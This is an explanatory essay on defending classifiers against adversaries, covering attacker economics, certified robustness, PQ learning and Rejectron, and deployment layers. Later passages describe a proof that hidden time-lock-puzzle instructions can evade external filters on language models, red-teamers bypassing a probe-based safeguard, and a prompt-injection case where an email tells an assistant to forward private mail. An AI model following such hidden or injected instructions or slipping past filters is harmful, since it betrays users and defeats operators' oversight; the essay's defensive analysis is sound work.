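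The evidence that machines can search for evasions comes from laboratory work, such as the automated attacks by McFadden and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues, and the UK's AI Security Institute. These results show that a search which once required an expert can run with little human work, but not how many criminals run one. The researchers chose targets that answered their queries, and they had no accounts to lose and no need to get money out of a victim afterwards. Facebook's layers would stop some of these searches, and so would a human analyst who noticed thousands of similar failures.

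Even so, automation makes attackers' past behaviour a weaker guide to what they will do next. Berlin says that calculating an adversarial example takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious common trace. Pierazzi and colleagues built a research version of such a tool in 2019, and they warn that somebody could sell the same thing as a service. Language models that write software would presumably make such a tool easier to build, and defenders who wait for it to appear in incident reports will learn of it only after attackers have used it.

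### What can each attacker afford?

The disagreement becomes easier to settle if testers report what an attack costs. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, argues that real attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect to profit, and calls worst-case scenarios "an exception—not the norm". Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that threat models include the attacker's costs. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. But of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

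A 2021 contest shows how much this omission can matter. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they sent: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982. By that measure, the winning attack took the least effort. But the winning team was two people who finished on the 42nd day, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on the 12th.

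If a day of one person's work costs $300, the winners' 84 days would cost $25,200 and the third contestant's 12 days $3,600. The winners would have spent an extra $21,600 to save 288 queries, which is worthwhile only if a query costs more than $75. It may cost that much if the attacker loses a stolen account with every failed query, but clearly not if he can test pages for free. The calculation overstates the winners' labour, because they deliberately waited to see how others did. The fourth team's 9,982 queries were probably automated and may have taken the least work.

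A tester can also work out which method each attacker would choose. In this invented example, a phisher pays $1 to put up each page and earns $20 from each one that gets past the detector.

| Method | Preparation cost | Pages that get through | Profit from 100 pages | Profit from 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | $0 | 2% | −$60 | −$600 |
| Simple visible changes | $50 | 15% | $150 | $1,950 |
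| Automated search, built by the phisher | $5,000 | 60% | −$3,900 | $6,000 |
| Automated search, bought as a service | $500 | 60% | $600 | $10,500 |

A small-time phisher uses the simple changes, as the phishing study found. This makes financial sense, because building his own search pays better only above 550 pages. If the operator retrains the detector after every 100 pages, each search has to start again, and nobody will build one for this purpose. But once somebody sells the search for $500, it pays better than the simple changes above 50 pages, and the same retraining no longer protects the operator. The success rate that an ordinary criminal can afford rises from 15% to 60% without any change in the detector.

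An operator can therefore put the attacker's total cost on the horizontal axis of a security evaluation curve, read off the error at the budgets he expects, and redraw the curve when a tool becomes cheaper. He will have to guess some of the costs, and the value of a success varies widely between attackers. A spy may value one official's password at $100,000. Raising the chance that a single page aimed at that official gets through from 15% to 60% is then worth $45,000 to the spy, and building the search costs him only $4,950 more than the simple changes. Against such an attacker, the error rate that matters to the operator is close to the one a worst-case test tries to measure.

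## Can a classifier be guaranteed to work on inputs an adversary chose?

An operator who expects a determined attacker would like a proof that the classifier works, because searching for attacks can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. No such proof is possible for a classifier that must answer on every input. Researchers have proved weaker guarantees for classifiers whose attackers can change natural inputs only slightly, and for classifiers that may abstain and can examine the incoming inputs together before deciding.

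### Why an unconditional guarantee is impossible

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why it is hard to guarantee that a classifier will work on inputs an adversary chose. First, training data cannot determine the labels of inputs far from them. If a spam filter is trained only on text messages, two rules can agree on every text message and disagree on every image, and the developer has no evidence for preferring either. Second, an attacker can find a single mistake and repeat it, which is called a test-set attack.

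Both problems can also arise without an attacker. A classifier trained on lung scans from before the pandemic may miss the signs of COVID-19. Each new scan may look normal by itself, even though a large group of similar scans would look suspicious.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Much of the theory of distribution shift limits the error on new data by measuring how far they differ from the old. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

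new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ.

Any two rules in the class the developer is choosing from disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new inputs. The quantity ½d is the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of old and new error that any single rule in the class can achieve.

A developer can estimate d without labels for the new data by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones in the way the rules allow. Measuring λ requires those labels, so without them the developer has to assume that some rule works well on both old and new inputs.

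The earlier filter gets 2% of text messages wrong. If images grow to 10% of traffic, two rules that agree on all text and disagree on all images make ½d equal to 10%. If λ is zero, the new error is at most 12%. The actual error was 11.8%, because the filter missed every image. The bound is nearly exact, but it holds even when every hostile message gets through.

The operator might instead apply the bound to the images alone. These don't overlap with the training data, so ½d is 100% and the bound exceeds 100%, which any classifier satisfies. A narrower class of rules could give a smaller d, but only because the developer assumes that what he learned from text carries over to images.

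Later results confirm that this weakness extends beyond one formula. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, note that success depends on similarities between the two distributions and study which assumptions are needed. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible emails is practically unlimited.

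### Certificates for small changes

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance of an input will alter the classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable way to get one for a large neural network. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them, and returns the most common answer.

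Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the theorem behind it, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p and q be the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

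(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes, with each pixel's colour values running from 0 to 1.

The theorem holds because noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies are classified as "spam". An attacker who moves the input by 0.3 can lower that share to no less than 75%. Lowering it to half requires a move of at least 0.64, which is the certified distance. The proof relies only on the noise and the vote, so it covers every attack within that distance, including new ones.

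The classifier has to estimate p from a sample. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 get the same label, they can conclude only that p is at least 99.93%, which limits the certified distance to about 3.2σ. Certifying a longer distance therefore requires more noise, which makes the picture harder to classify.

The table gives their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and certifies to at least the stated distance.

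| Distance | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 68% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 68% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 68% | 29% |

Accuracy without an attack falls from 79% to 68% because the last three rows use twice as much noise. Smoothing also lowers accuracy somewhat at the lower noise level. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an image classifier that is 88.6% accurate without smoothing, but that model is larger, so the comparison is rough.

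Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results the best so far, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, which leaves a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the 74%. Their improvement came from fixing a distribution shift inside the defence. The system uses an image-generating model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it, and the cleaned-up picture differs from the original. They trained the classifier on the cleaned-up pictures on which it performed worst.

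*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image and gives only a probable guarantee. The 0.1% risk applies to each certification, so an attacker who submits an image that should not be certified 1,000 times could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. LipNeXt instead limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Its certificates hold with certainty, and the paper extends the method to models with billions of parameters.

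Researchers have also begun to certify security tools. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with the share of inputs that withstood a fixed set of attacks prepared on a substitute model. That share was higher than the certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the share counts only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack. The rest may arise because the certificate is conservative or the attacks were weak, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these causes.

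### Why a certificate does not cover freely chosen inputs

Certified accuracy describes natural test inputs and inputs close to them. On a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, a distance of 3.0 is enough to turn three black pixels white, or to change every colour value by about 1.7 levels out of 255. A 50 by 50 pixel patch that changes each colour value by half its range moves the image a distance of about 43. The advertisers in *Stealthy Porn* used distortions that anybody could see, so they would have had no reason to stay within 3.0.

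An attacker can also submit unmodified images and rely on the classifier's ordinary errors, which is called the test-set attack. The classifier in the top row of the table gets 21% of natural images wrong.

A classifier can issue a certificate for a wrong answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything would certify every input. If a spammer writes a message that the filter confidently classifies as legitimate, the certificate guarantees only that slightly different versions will also get through.

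Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, and they recommend showing them only to trusted users. They think certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". That seems too harsh for settings where the attacker can make only small changes to an input they did not choose, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for such settings and found few.

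### Abstaining after seeing the whole batch

Goldwasser and colleagues place no limit on what the attacker may submit. In return, they let the classifier abstain and let it examine a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to abstain on. They call this combination "redaction".

The simplest example is an interval on a line. Suppose a program is malicious exactly when some number computed from it lies between two unknown limits. In the training data, malicious programs have the values 40, 45 and 52, and the nearest harmless values on either side are 31 and 60. The lower limit must be between 31 and 40, and the upper limit between 52 and 60. A classifier that abstains in those two ranges makes no errors on other values, whatever the attacker sends.

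Now suppose the developer has 1,000 harmless programs and no malware. The malicious interval cannot contain any of the harmless values, so it must lie in a single gap between neighbouring values or beyond either end. The developer doesn't know which, but he can count the test inputs in each region. In a batch of 1,000, he finds 200 in one gap and at most five in any other region. If he abstains on the crowded gap and calls everything else harmless, he makes at most five errors.

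An attacker who repeatedly exploits the same classifier error produces a cluster of inputs that reveals the attack. Natural inputs are little affected, because a region that normally receives 1% of them has only about a 0.004% chance of being empty in a training set of 1,000.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this in their definition of PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the test inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a rule h and a set S of inputs, then applies h to inputs in S and abstains on all others.

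Two quantities measure the result:

- The error on Q is the probability that an input from Q is in S and h gets it wrong.
- The rejection rate on P is the probability that an input from P is outside S.

A PQ learner must keep the sum of the two below any chosen ε, with high probability, for every P and Q and every true rule in a stated class. It must do so with reasonable computing time and a reasonable number of examples.

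It is easy to limit errors or rejections alone. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that a classifier can avoid all errors by rejecting every input, or avoid all rejections by calling every input harmless. The definition limits rejections on the training distribution P because they can't be limited on the test distribution Q. If every test input is of an unfamiliar kind, the right response may be to reject them all.

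### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for test inputs that the training data leave undecided.

1. It trains a rule h that fits every labelled training example.
2. It takes in the unlabelled test batch and begins by accepting everything.
3. It searches the class for a second rule, c, that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with h on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
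4. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, it rejects every input on which they disagree and returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and uses h on all inputs it has not rejected.

In the example without malware, h labels every input harmless. The best c labels inputs in the crowded gap malicious, so the two rules disagree on 200 of the 1,000 test inputs, or 20%. This is above ε, which is set to 1%, so Rejectron rejects the gap. The next c disagrees with h on at most five inputs, or 0.5%, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops.

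When Rejectron stops, errors are below ε. The true rule belongs to the class and fits the training data, so it is always one of the candidates for c. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on that many inputs, and Rejectron would have continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so it runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds.

Rejectron rarely rejects natural inputs because it never rejects a training example. New natural inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a simple enough rejection region that contains no training examples will probably contain few new natural inputs.

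Step 3 requires only an ordinary training program that minimises errors. Rejectron gives it n + 1 copies of each training example with h's label, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label. Disagreeing with h on even one training example adds n + 1 errors, which is more than agreeing with all the reversed test labels could remove.

### What the guarantee costs

The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. When training and test data share a distribution, the usual error with n training examples is d/n, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Rejectron's error rate and rejection rate are each about √(d/n).

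With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the usual figure, d/n, is 0.01%, while Rejectron's, √(d/n), is 1%. Ten times as much data makes the usual figure ten times smaller but Rejectron's only about three times smaller. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor.

A version of the guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the true rule, h and the algorithm. The attacker receives a batch of natural inputs and can replace any number of them with any inputs before Rejectron chooses which to reject. For d = 10, with 100,000 inputs each in the training set and the batch, the bound including constants and logarithms is at most 5.9% errors in the altered batch and rejection of at most 5.9% of the original inputs. With a million inputs in each, both limits fall to 2.0%.

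This result is remarkable because the same attacker could drive an ordinary classifier's error to 100%. But the 5.9% is a share of the whole batch. If 5,000 of 100,000 messages are hostile, the guarantee permits up to 5,900 errors, enough to let every hostile message through. An operator who receives a low proportion of hostile messages needs far more data before the guarantee offers any protection.

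### A test with repeated errors

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters. For each letter, the attacker found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel in each by an amount too small to see. The researchers mixed these copies with an equal number of natural images.

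SelectiveNet, a leading classifier that can abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on natural letters and 76.78% under attack. The higher figure presumably covers only the repeated images, since half of the mixed set was natural letters, which SelectiveNet rarely misclassified. Its rule for when to abstain was fixed before it received the test batch, so the rule could not take into account that the same few images kept appearing.

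The alternative, a simplified variant of Rejectron, trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejects whatever looks like a test image. Goldwasser and colleagues report that, with a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on the attacked batch and rejected few natural letters.

Eight images repeated 3,000 times each are easy to spot, and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. The theorem's numbers would not apply to the neural network they used, because large networks typically have a VC dimension far above 56,000, which makes √(d/n) greater than 1.

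### The conditions

The guarantee requires the true labels to stay the same. Rejectron cannot detect a change in what users count as spam.

Some rule in the class must also be perfect, or close to it. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of both the old and the new data, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections will both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a newer algorithm. Its limit on error is roughly the sum of the unavoidable error and the training error, divided by the permitted rejection rate. If that sum is 1%, permitting 10% rejections gives a 10% limit on error, and permitting only 2% raises the limit to 50%.

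The test inputs have to arrive in batches. A mail server could hold messages for a few minutes, but a door with face recognition has to decide about each visitor immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could classify images immediately, then run the algorithm daily to flag some for inspection.

Finally, the guarantee does not limit how many hostile or merely new inputs the classifier rejects. The rejection rate on the test data can exceed the rate on natural training data by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. The classifier may therefore reject harmless apps written for a new version of Android along with new malware. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data leave out a group of people, such as those with darker skin in a set of face photographs, because most of the rejected inputs would then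 come from that group.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron needs a training program that always finds the rule with the fewest errors, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid this by weakening the guarantee. Their learner either rejects the whole test batch or accepts it and returns a rule. With high probability, any rule it returns has low error on the test distribution, and it accepts whenever the test and training distributions are the same.

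One of their methods compares averages, variances and similar statistics of the training and test inputs, and rejects the test batch if any differ too much. Another finds the region where the training data leave the answer uncertain and checks that few test inputs fall inside it, much as in the interval example. These methods are efficient for several classes of classifiers, including halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. But they assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal distribution, and real email doesn't follow one.

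That assumption is hard to drop. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training distribution, any efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole batches can be converted into an efficient PQ learner. When the batch learner rejects a batch, it has detected a difference between training and test inputs. The conversion uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions that contain almost only test inputs.

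So judging whole batches is no easier than judging single inputs. For halfspaces, an efficient method of either kind would also solve a problem in learning theory that has been open for decades. Klivans and colleagues showed that efficient PQ learning of halfspaces becomes possible if, before seeing the test batch, the learner can choose inputs and get their labels.

Rejecting whole batches would also help some attackers. The definition doesn't require a batch to be accepted if anything has changed, so a spammer who alters a small part of the traffic might get all of the day's mail rejected.

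### Can a filter block every harmful prompt?

Classifiers that guard language models face another obstacle. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but cannot be solved without a known amount of computing. Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves a puzzle hidden in an innocent-looking prompt and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time or even detect it.

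The theorem has several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model and cannot see its internal workings.
- The filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, and these must be varied enough to hide a puzzle in.

If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result relies on a weaker cryptographic assumption and extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for an efficient program. Ball and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, no efficient filter that reads the model's answers can tell harmful ones from harmless ones, even if it runs longer than the model. This second result applies only when the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as it might be in a complicated business plan, and not when any chemist would recognise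 the answer as a recipe for a weapon.

These results do not contradict Rejectron's guarantee, which holds only if the true rule belongs to a class that Rejectron can search. In Ball and colleagues' construction, separating harmful prompts from innocent ones takes more computing power than the filter has.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone. Their proof is narrower, showing that no filtering method works for every possible model. They admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that security flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it is not evidence that models now in use hide instructions in this way,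 or that a filter cannot stop most attacks in practice.

Defences that fall outside the theorem's assumptions remain possible. A developer can give the filter as much computing time as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model. The developer can also run a slower check afterwards, which would be too late to block an answer but could identify the account that requested it. A third option is to give the filter access to the model's internals. Anthropic's activation probe has this access, so the theorem about external filters does not cover it. But nobody has proved that such a probe catches every harmful prompt, and red-teamers have got past the system that uses one.

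## How should a classifier be deployed where people are trying to beat it?

No classifier can be right about every input an attacker might choose, so operators have to decide how strict to make theirs and what other safeguards to use with it. How strict it can be depends largely on how many false alarms they can handle, and therefore on how rare attacks are.

### How the base rate limits the threshold

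Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day, each noting something a user or program did. He assumes two intrusions a day that affect ten records each, so 20 records are hostile, a base rate of 0.002%. The table shows what happens if a detector flags all 20.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
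|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, two in three alarms are real. At 0.1%, only about one in fifty is real, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless records and catches every attack.

If b is the base rate, d the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is bd/(bd + (1 − b)f). When attacks are rare, at least half of the alarms are real only if f is at most about bd, which is 0.002% here. The true-positive rate matters much less. If the detector catches 70% of hostile records instead of all of them, the share of real alarms in the first row falls only from 67% to 58%.

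An operator can make a detector stricter by lowering the score at which it raises an alarm. Suppose this increases the true-positive rate from 70% to 100% and the false-positive rate from 0.001% to 0.1%. The detector then catches six more hostile records a day and raises 990 more false alarms, or 165 for each extra hostile record caught.

The extra detections are useful only if somebody still reads the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

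An attacker can lower the share of alarms that are real by attacking less often. With one intrusion a month, ten of the month's 30 million records are hostile. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the detector raises 300 false alarms, and about one alarm in 31 is real.

Cárdenas and Baras advise designers to state what counts as one input as well as how likely an attack is. If Axelsson's detector judges records in groups of ten, it has 100,000 inputs a day, two of them hostile. A false-positive rate of 0.001% then produces one false alarm a day, instead of the ten it would produce if the detector judged each record separately. The share of alarms that are real stays the same, but the analyst reads three alarms a day instead of 30. Cárdenas and Baras also recommend plotting the true-positive rate against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate,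 because operators seldom know the actual rate.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm sets off. If one alarm in 51 is real and every check costs the same, checking them is worthwhile only when catching an attack saves more than the cost of 51 checks. A bank might therefore ask for a second password at a low fraud score and block the payment only at a high one. With automatic blocking, false alarms disrupt users instead of taking up analysts' time, which is why Anthropic could not release a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

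### Less feedback and fewer attempts

The operator can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find by telling users less. If a spam filter shows its score, a spammer can add one word to a message and see whether the score falls. If the filter shows only whether it blocked the message, he learns from this test only if the message was already close to the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues list such limits among the defences for language models, but warn that they can restrict legitimate uses. A customer whose bank refuses a payment without giving a reason can't correct an honest mistake.

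Hiding the score slows an attacker down but doesn't stop him. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn to imitate it. The attacker's task is easier because at least one rule of the kind the defender uses, the classifier itself, always fits those decisions perfectly, while there may be no such rule that perfectly fits the true classes.

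Limits on attempts reduce the number of decisions an attacker sees and make each one cost more. Suppose one try in 1,000 gets past a filter, and the operator closes an account after three blocked messages in a year. An attacker then needs about 333 accounts on average to succeed once. These cost about $1,000 at $3 each, or about $10,000 if an identity check raises the price to $30. This assumes that tries are independent. An attacker who applies what he learns from one account to the next needs fewer.

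The limit also affects honest users. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages a year has an 8% chance of triggering at least three false alarms and losing the account. If the operator allows ten blocked messages instead, that chance falls below one in a million, but the attacker needs only about 100 accounts. In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread among users than this calculation assumes, so a chemist whose normal work resembles a forbidden topic may reach either limit quickly.

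None of this helps against an attacker who can practise on his own copy of the classifier.

### Repeats and human review

An attacker who finds a classifier's mistake will usually want to exploit it again. An operator can store a fingerprint of every input that staff confirm is hostile and block later copies, but this only works after somebody has found the first miss. Blocking near-copies too stops some attackers who vary each message, but also causes more false positives. The operator can also look for unusual clusters of similar inputs before anyone knows whether they are hostile, which is the idea behind abstaining on a whole batch in PQ learning.

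The classifier can abstain on doubtful inputs and send them to a person. An attacker then gains nothing from an input that gets just past the threshold, because a person still reviews it. Review takes staff time and causes delay. If a service receives 100,000 inputs a day and its staff can review 200, the classifier can abstain on only 0.2% of inputs. An attacker can also fill the review queue on purpose, as with the drift monitor for Android apps, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. Letting the excess through would allow the attacker to avoid review, while holding it would allow him to delay everyone else.

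Reviewers also never see hostile inputs that the classifier confidently accepts. A separate detector for such inputs does not solve the problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly.

### When random decisions help

An operator with two classifiers can choose between them at random for each input, so that an attacker doesn't know which one he has to beat. Vorobeychik and Li studied when this is worth doing.

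In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for one input that beats a particular classifier. Suppose filters A and B disagree on 10% of inputs, the operator uses each half the time, and the attacker has an input that beats A. That input always works when the system uses A. It works 90% of the time when the system uses B, assuming B agrees with A on this input as often as on any other. Each attempt therefore succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 100% if the operator always used A. If the operator used A 70% of the time, an attacker aiming at A would succeed 97% of the time. The defender does best by using each filter equally often, even if one is more accurate.

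Switching between two filters gains little when both are good. Two filters that each get 2% of inputs wrong can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack still works at least 98% of the time. To lower that success rate to 80%, the filters would have to disagree on 40% of inputs, and at least one of them would have an average-case error of 20% or more. An input that beats both filters works every time, however the operator chooses between them.

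Randomising between filters rarely helps against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs rather than aiming for one specific mistake. Suppose two filters have ordinary error rates of 2% and 5%, and an attack makes either one wrong on 30% of inputs without changing its error rate on the rest. The better filter alone gets 31.4% wrong, while choosing between the two with equal probability gets 32.5% wrong. Vorobeychik and Li find exceptions, such as when the better filter is much easier to attack and randomising leads the attacker to target the other one.

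Choosing between filters at random also makes the system harder to imitate. One set of tests used Enron email and two filters, each with half of the features. This protection weakened as the defender trained the filters on more data, probably because they became more alike.

### Retraining and repair

Retraining a classifier can make an attacker's knowledge of it outdated. The Android malware results in REPLICANT suggest that operators should train on both newly labelled inputs and newly generated attacks, since neither was enough alone. Doing both requires labels and computing time, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

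Attackers can also exploit retraining. Some detectors learn what is normal on a network and flag everything else, and Axelsson warns that an intruder may gradually train such a detector to treat his activity as normal. Operators can reduce this risk by checking new examples before training on them. They should also keep old attacks in the training and test data, since spammers may return to a trick once a filter no longer catches it.

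The faster an operator fixes a bypass, the less the attacker earns from it. Suppose a bypass costs $5,000 to find and earns $500 a day, so the attacker breaks even after ten days. If the operator takes eight days to notice it and four to fix it, the attacker makes $1,000. If the fix takes one day instead of four, the attacker loses $500. A temporary rule that blocks the known attack is usually quicker than retraining, but a hurried rule may also block many legitimate users, so the operator should first test it on recent harmless traffic.

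### Why the miss rates of layers do not multiply

Most operators use several of these measures together. Multiplying their miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the misses are independent. In that case, three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%.

Filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks. If three filters all miss the same 5% of attacks and their other misses are independent, the combined miss rate is about 5%, which is fifty times the 0.1% expected if all their misses were independent. Vassilev and colleagues note that a classifier guarding a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model.

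Even the 5% is an average over a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who finds one input that beats all three filters can keep sending it and succeed 100% of the time, whatever each filter's miss rate is. Multiplying the miss rates therefore does not give an upper limit on the worst-case error.

The combined false-positive rate is closer to the sum of the filters' individual rates. If three filters each flag a different 0.1% of harmless inputs, and one flag is enough to block an input, the system blocks 0.3% of harmless inputs. On Axelsson's network, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day.

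Layers can still greatly increase the attacker's work, especially if he can't tell which one stopped him. Suppose there are three filters that fail independently, and each misses one in 1,000 random variations of a message. If the system reveals which filter blocked a message, the attacker can beat them one at a time in about 3,000 tries, provided that beating one doesn't undo his success against another. If it reveals only that the message was blocked, he has to beat all three at once, which takes a billion tries on average. In practice the filters' mistakes would overlap, so he would need far fewer than a billion.

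Layers are less likely to share mistakes when they examine different things. Rewording a message may fool two text filters, but it does not affect a check on the account's age. Vassilev and colleagues caution that using different kinds of data is not enough. Models that combine text and images can still fail when an attacker alters only one of the two. An operator should therefore have testers attack the complete system and measure how often they get past every layer.

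### Limiting what a miss can do

Some measures reduce the harm from a successful attack rather than its likelihood. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that a language model will produce malicious output if malicious people have access to it. The designer then considers what that output could do.

Suppose an assistant reads a user's email, and a hostile message tells it to forward private mail or to send copies of that message to everybody in the address book. If the assistant has permission to read and summarise messages but not to send them, it cannot carry out those instructions, even if every filter misses them. Designers can also divide the work between models with different permissions, or let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a narrow interface. For example, a model that reads invoices might be able to pass on only a supplier number,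 an amount and a date.

These restrictions make the assistant less useful. An operator can restore some functions by asking the user to approve each risky action, but people who approve fifty harmless requests a day may stop reading them, much like Axelsson's analysts with their false alarms. Approval therefore works best for rare actions.

A developer can also try to remove the knowledge or skills an attacker wants from the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may prevent the model from learning a harmful skill, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can make it worse at other tasks and at recognising harmful content. Attackers have recovered knowledge that developers had tried to remove after training.

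### Finding the attacks that got through

An analyst or an annoyed user can report a false alarm, but a missed attack looks like ordinary traffic to the operator. A fall in the number of alarms may therefore mean that attackers have given up or that they have found a way through.

Checking a random sample of accepted records works poorly when attacks are rare. If Axelsson's detector catches 14 of the 20 hostile records among the million that arrive each day, it misses six. An analyst would have to check about 390,000 accepted records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

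Logs of past attempts can help reviewers choose which accepted inputs to check. If a filter blocks nine messages from one user and then accepts a tenth that closely resembles them, a reviewer should look at the tenth. Reviewers should also check inputs that score just below the blocking threshold more often than other accepted inputs, although this will not reveal attacks that the classifier confidently accepts.

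Operators often learn the true class late, when a victim complains or an antivirus company recognises a file. If victims report 30% of frauds within a month, a month with 100 missed frauds will at first appear to have had 30. The operator can correct for the usual delay by dividing by 0.3, but this estimate will be too low if criminals switch to a fraud that victims take longer to notice. The measured error rate may then fall while the classifier is getting worse.

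A second detector running on the same traffic can help estimate how many attacks were missed. If one detector finds 80 attacks, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, then the first caught 80% of the attacks the second found. If it caught the same share of all attacks, there were about 100, and about ten got past both detectors. Attacks that tend to fool both detectors make this estimate too low, so it is better treated as a minimum.

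Operators can also insert known attacks to check that the classifier, the reviewers and the repair process still work, but this tests them only against attacks that somebody has already thought of.

### Official guidance and law

Vassilev and colleagues published NIST's taxonomy in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. They recommend continuing to evaluate systems after release, since an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time or luck would find. They think testing before release is still worthwhile, because it can make attacks harder than many attackers are willing to attempt. Most defences have not been proven to work, so organisations may also need measures other than testing. They leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

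Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

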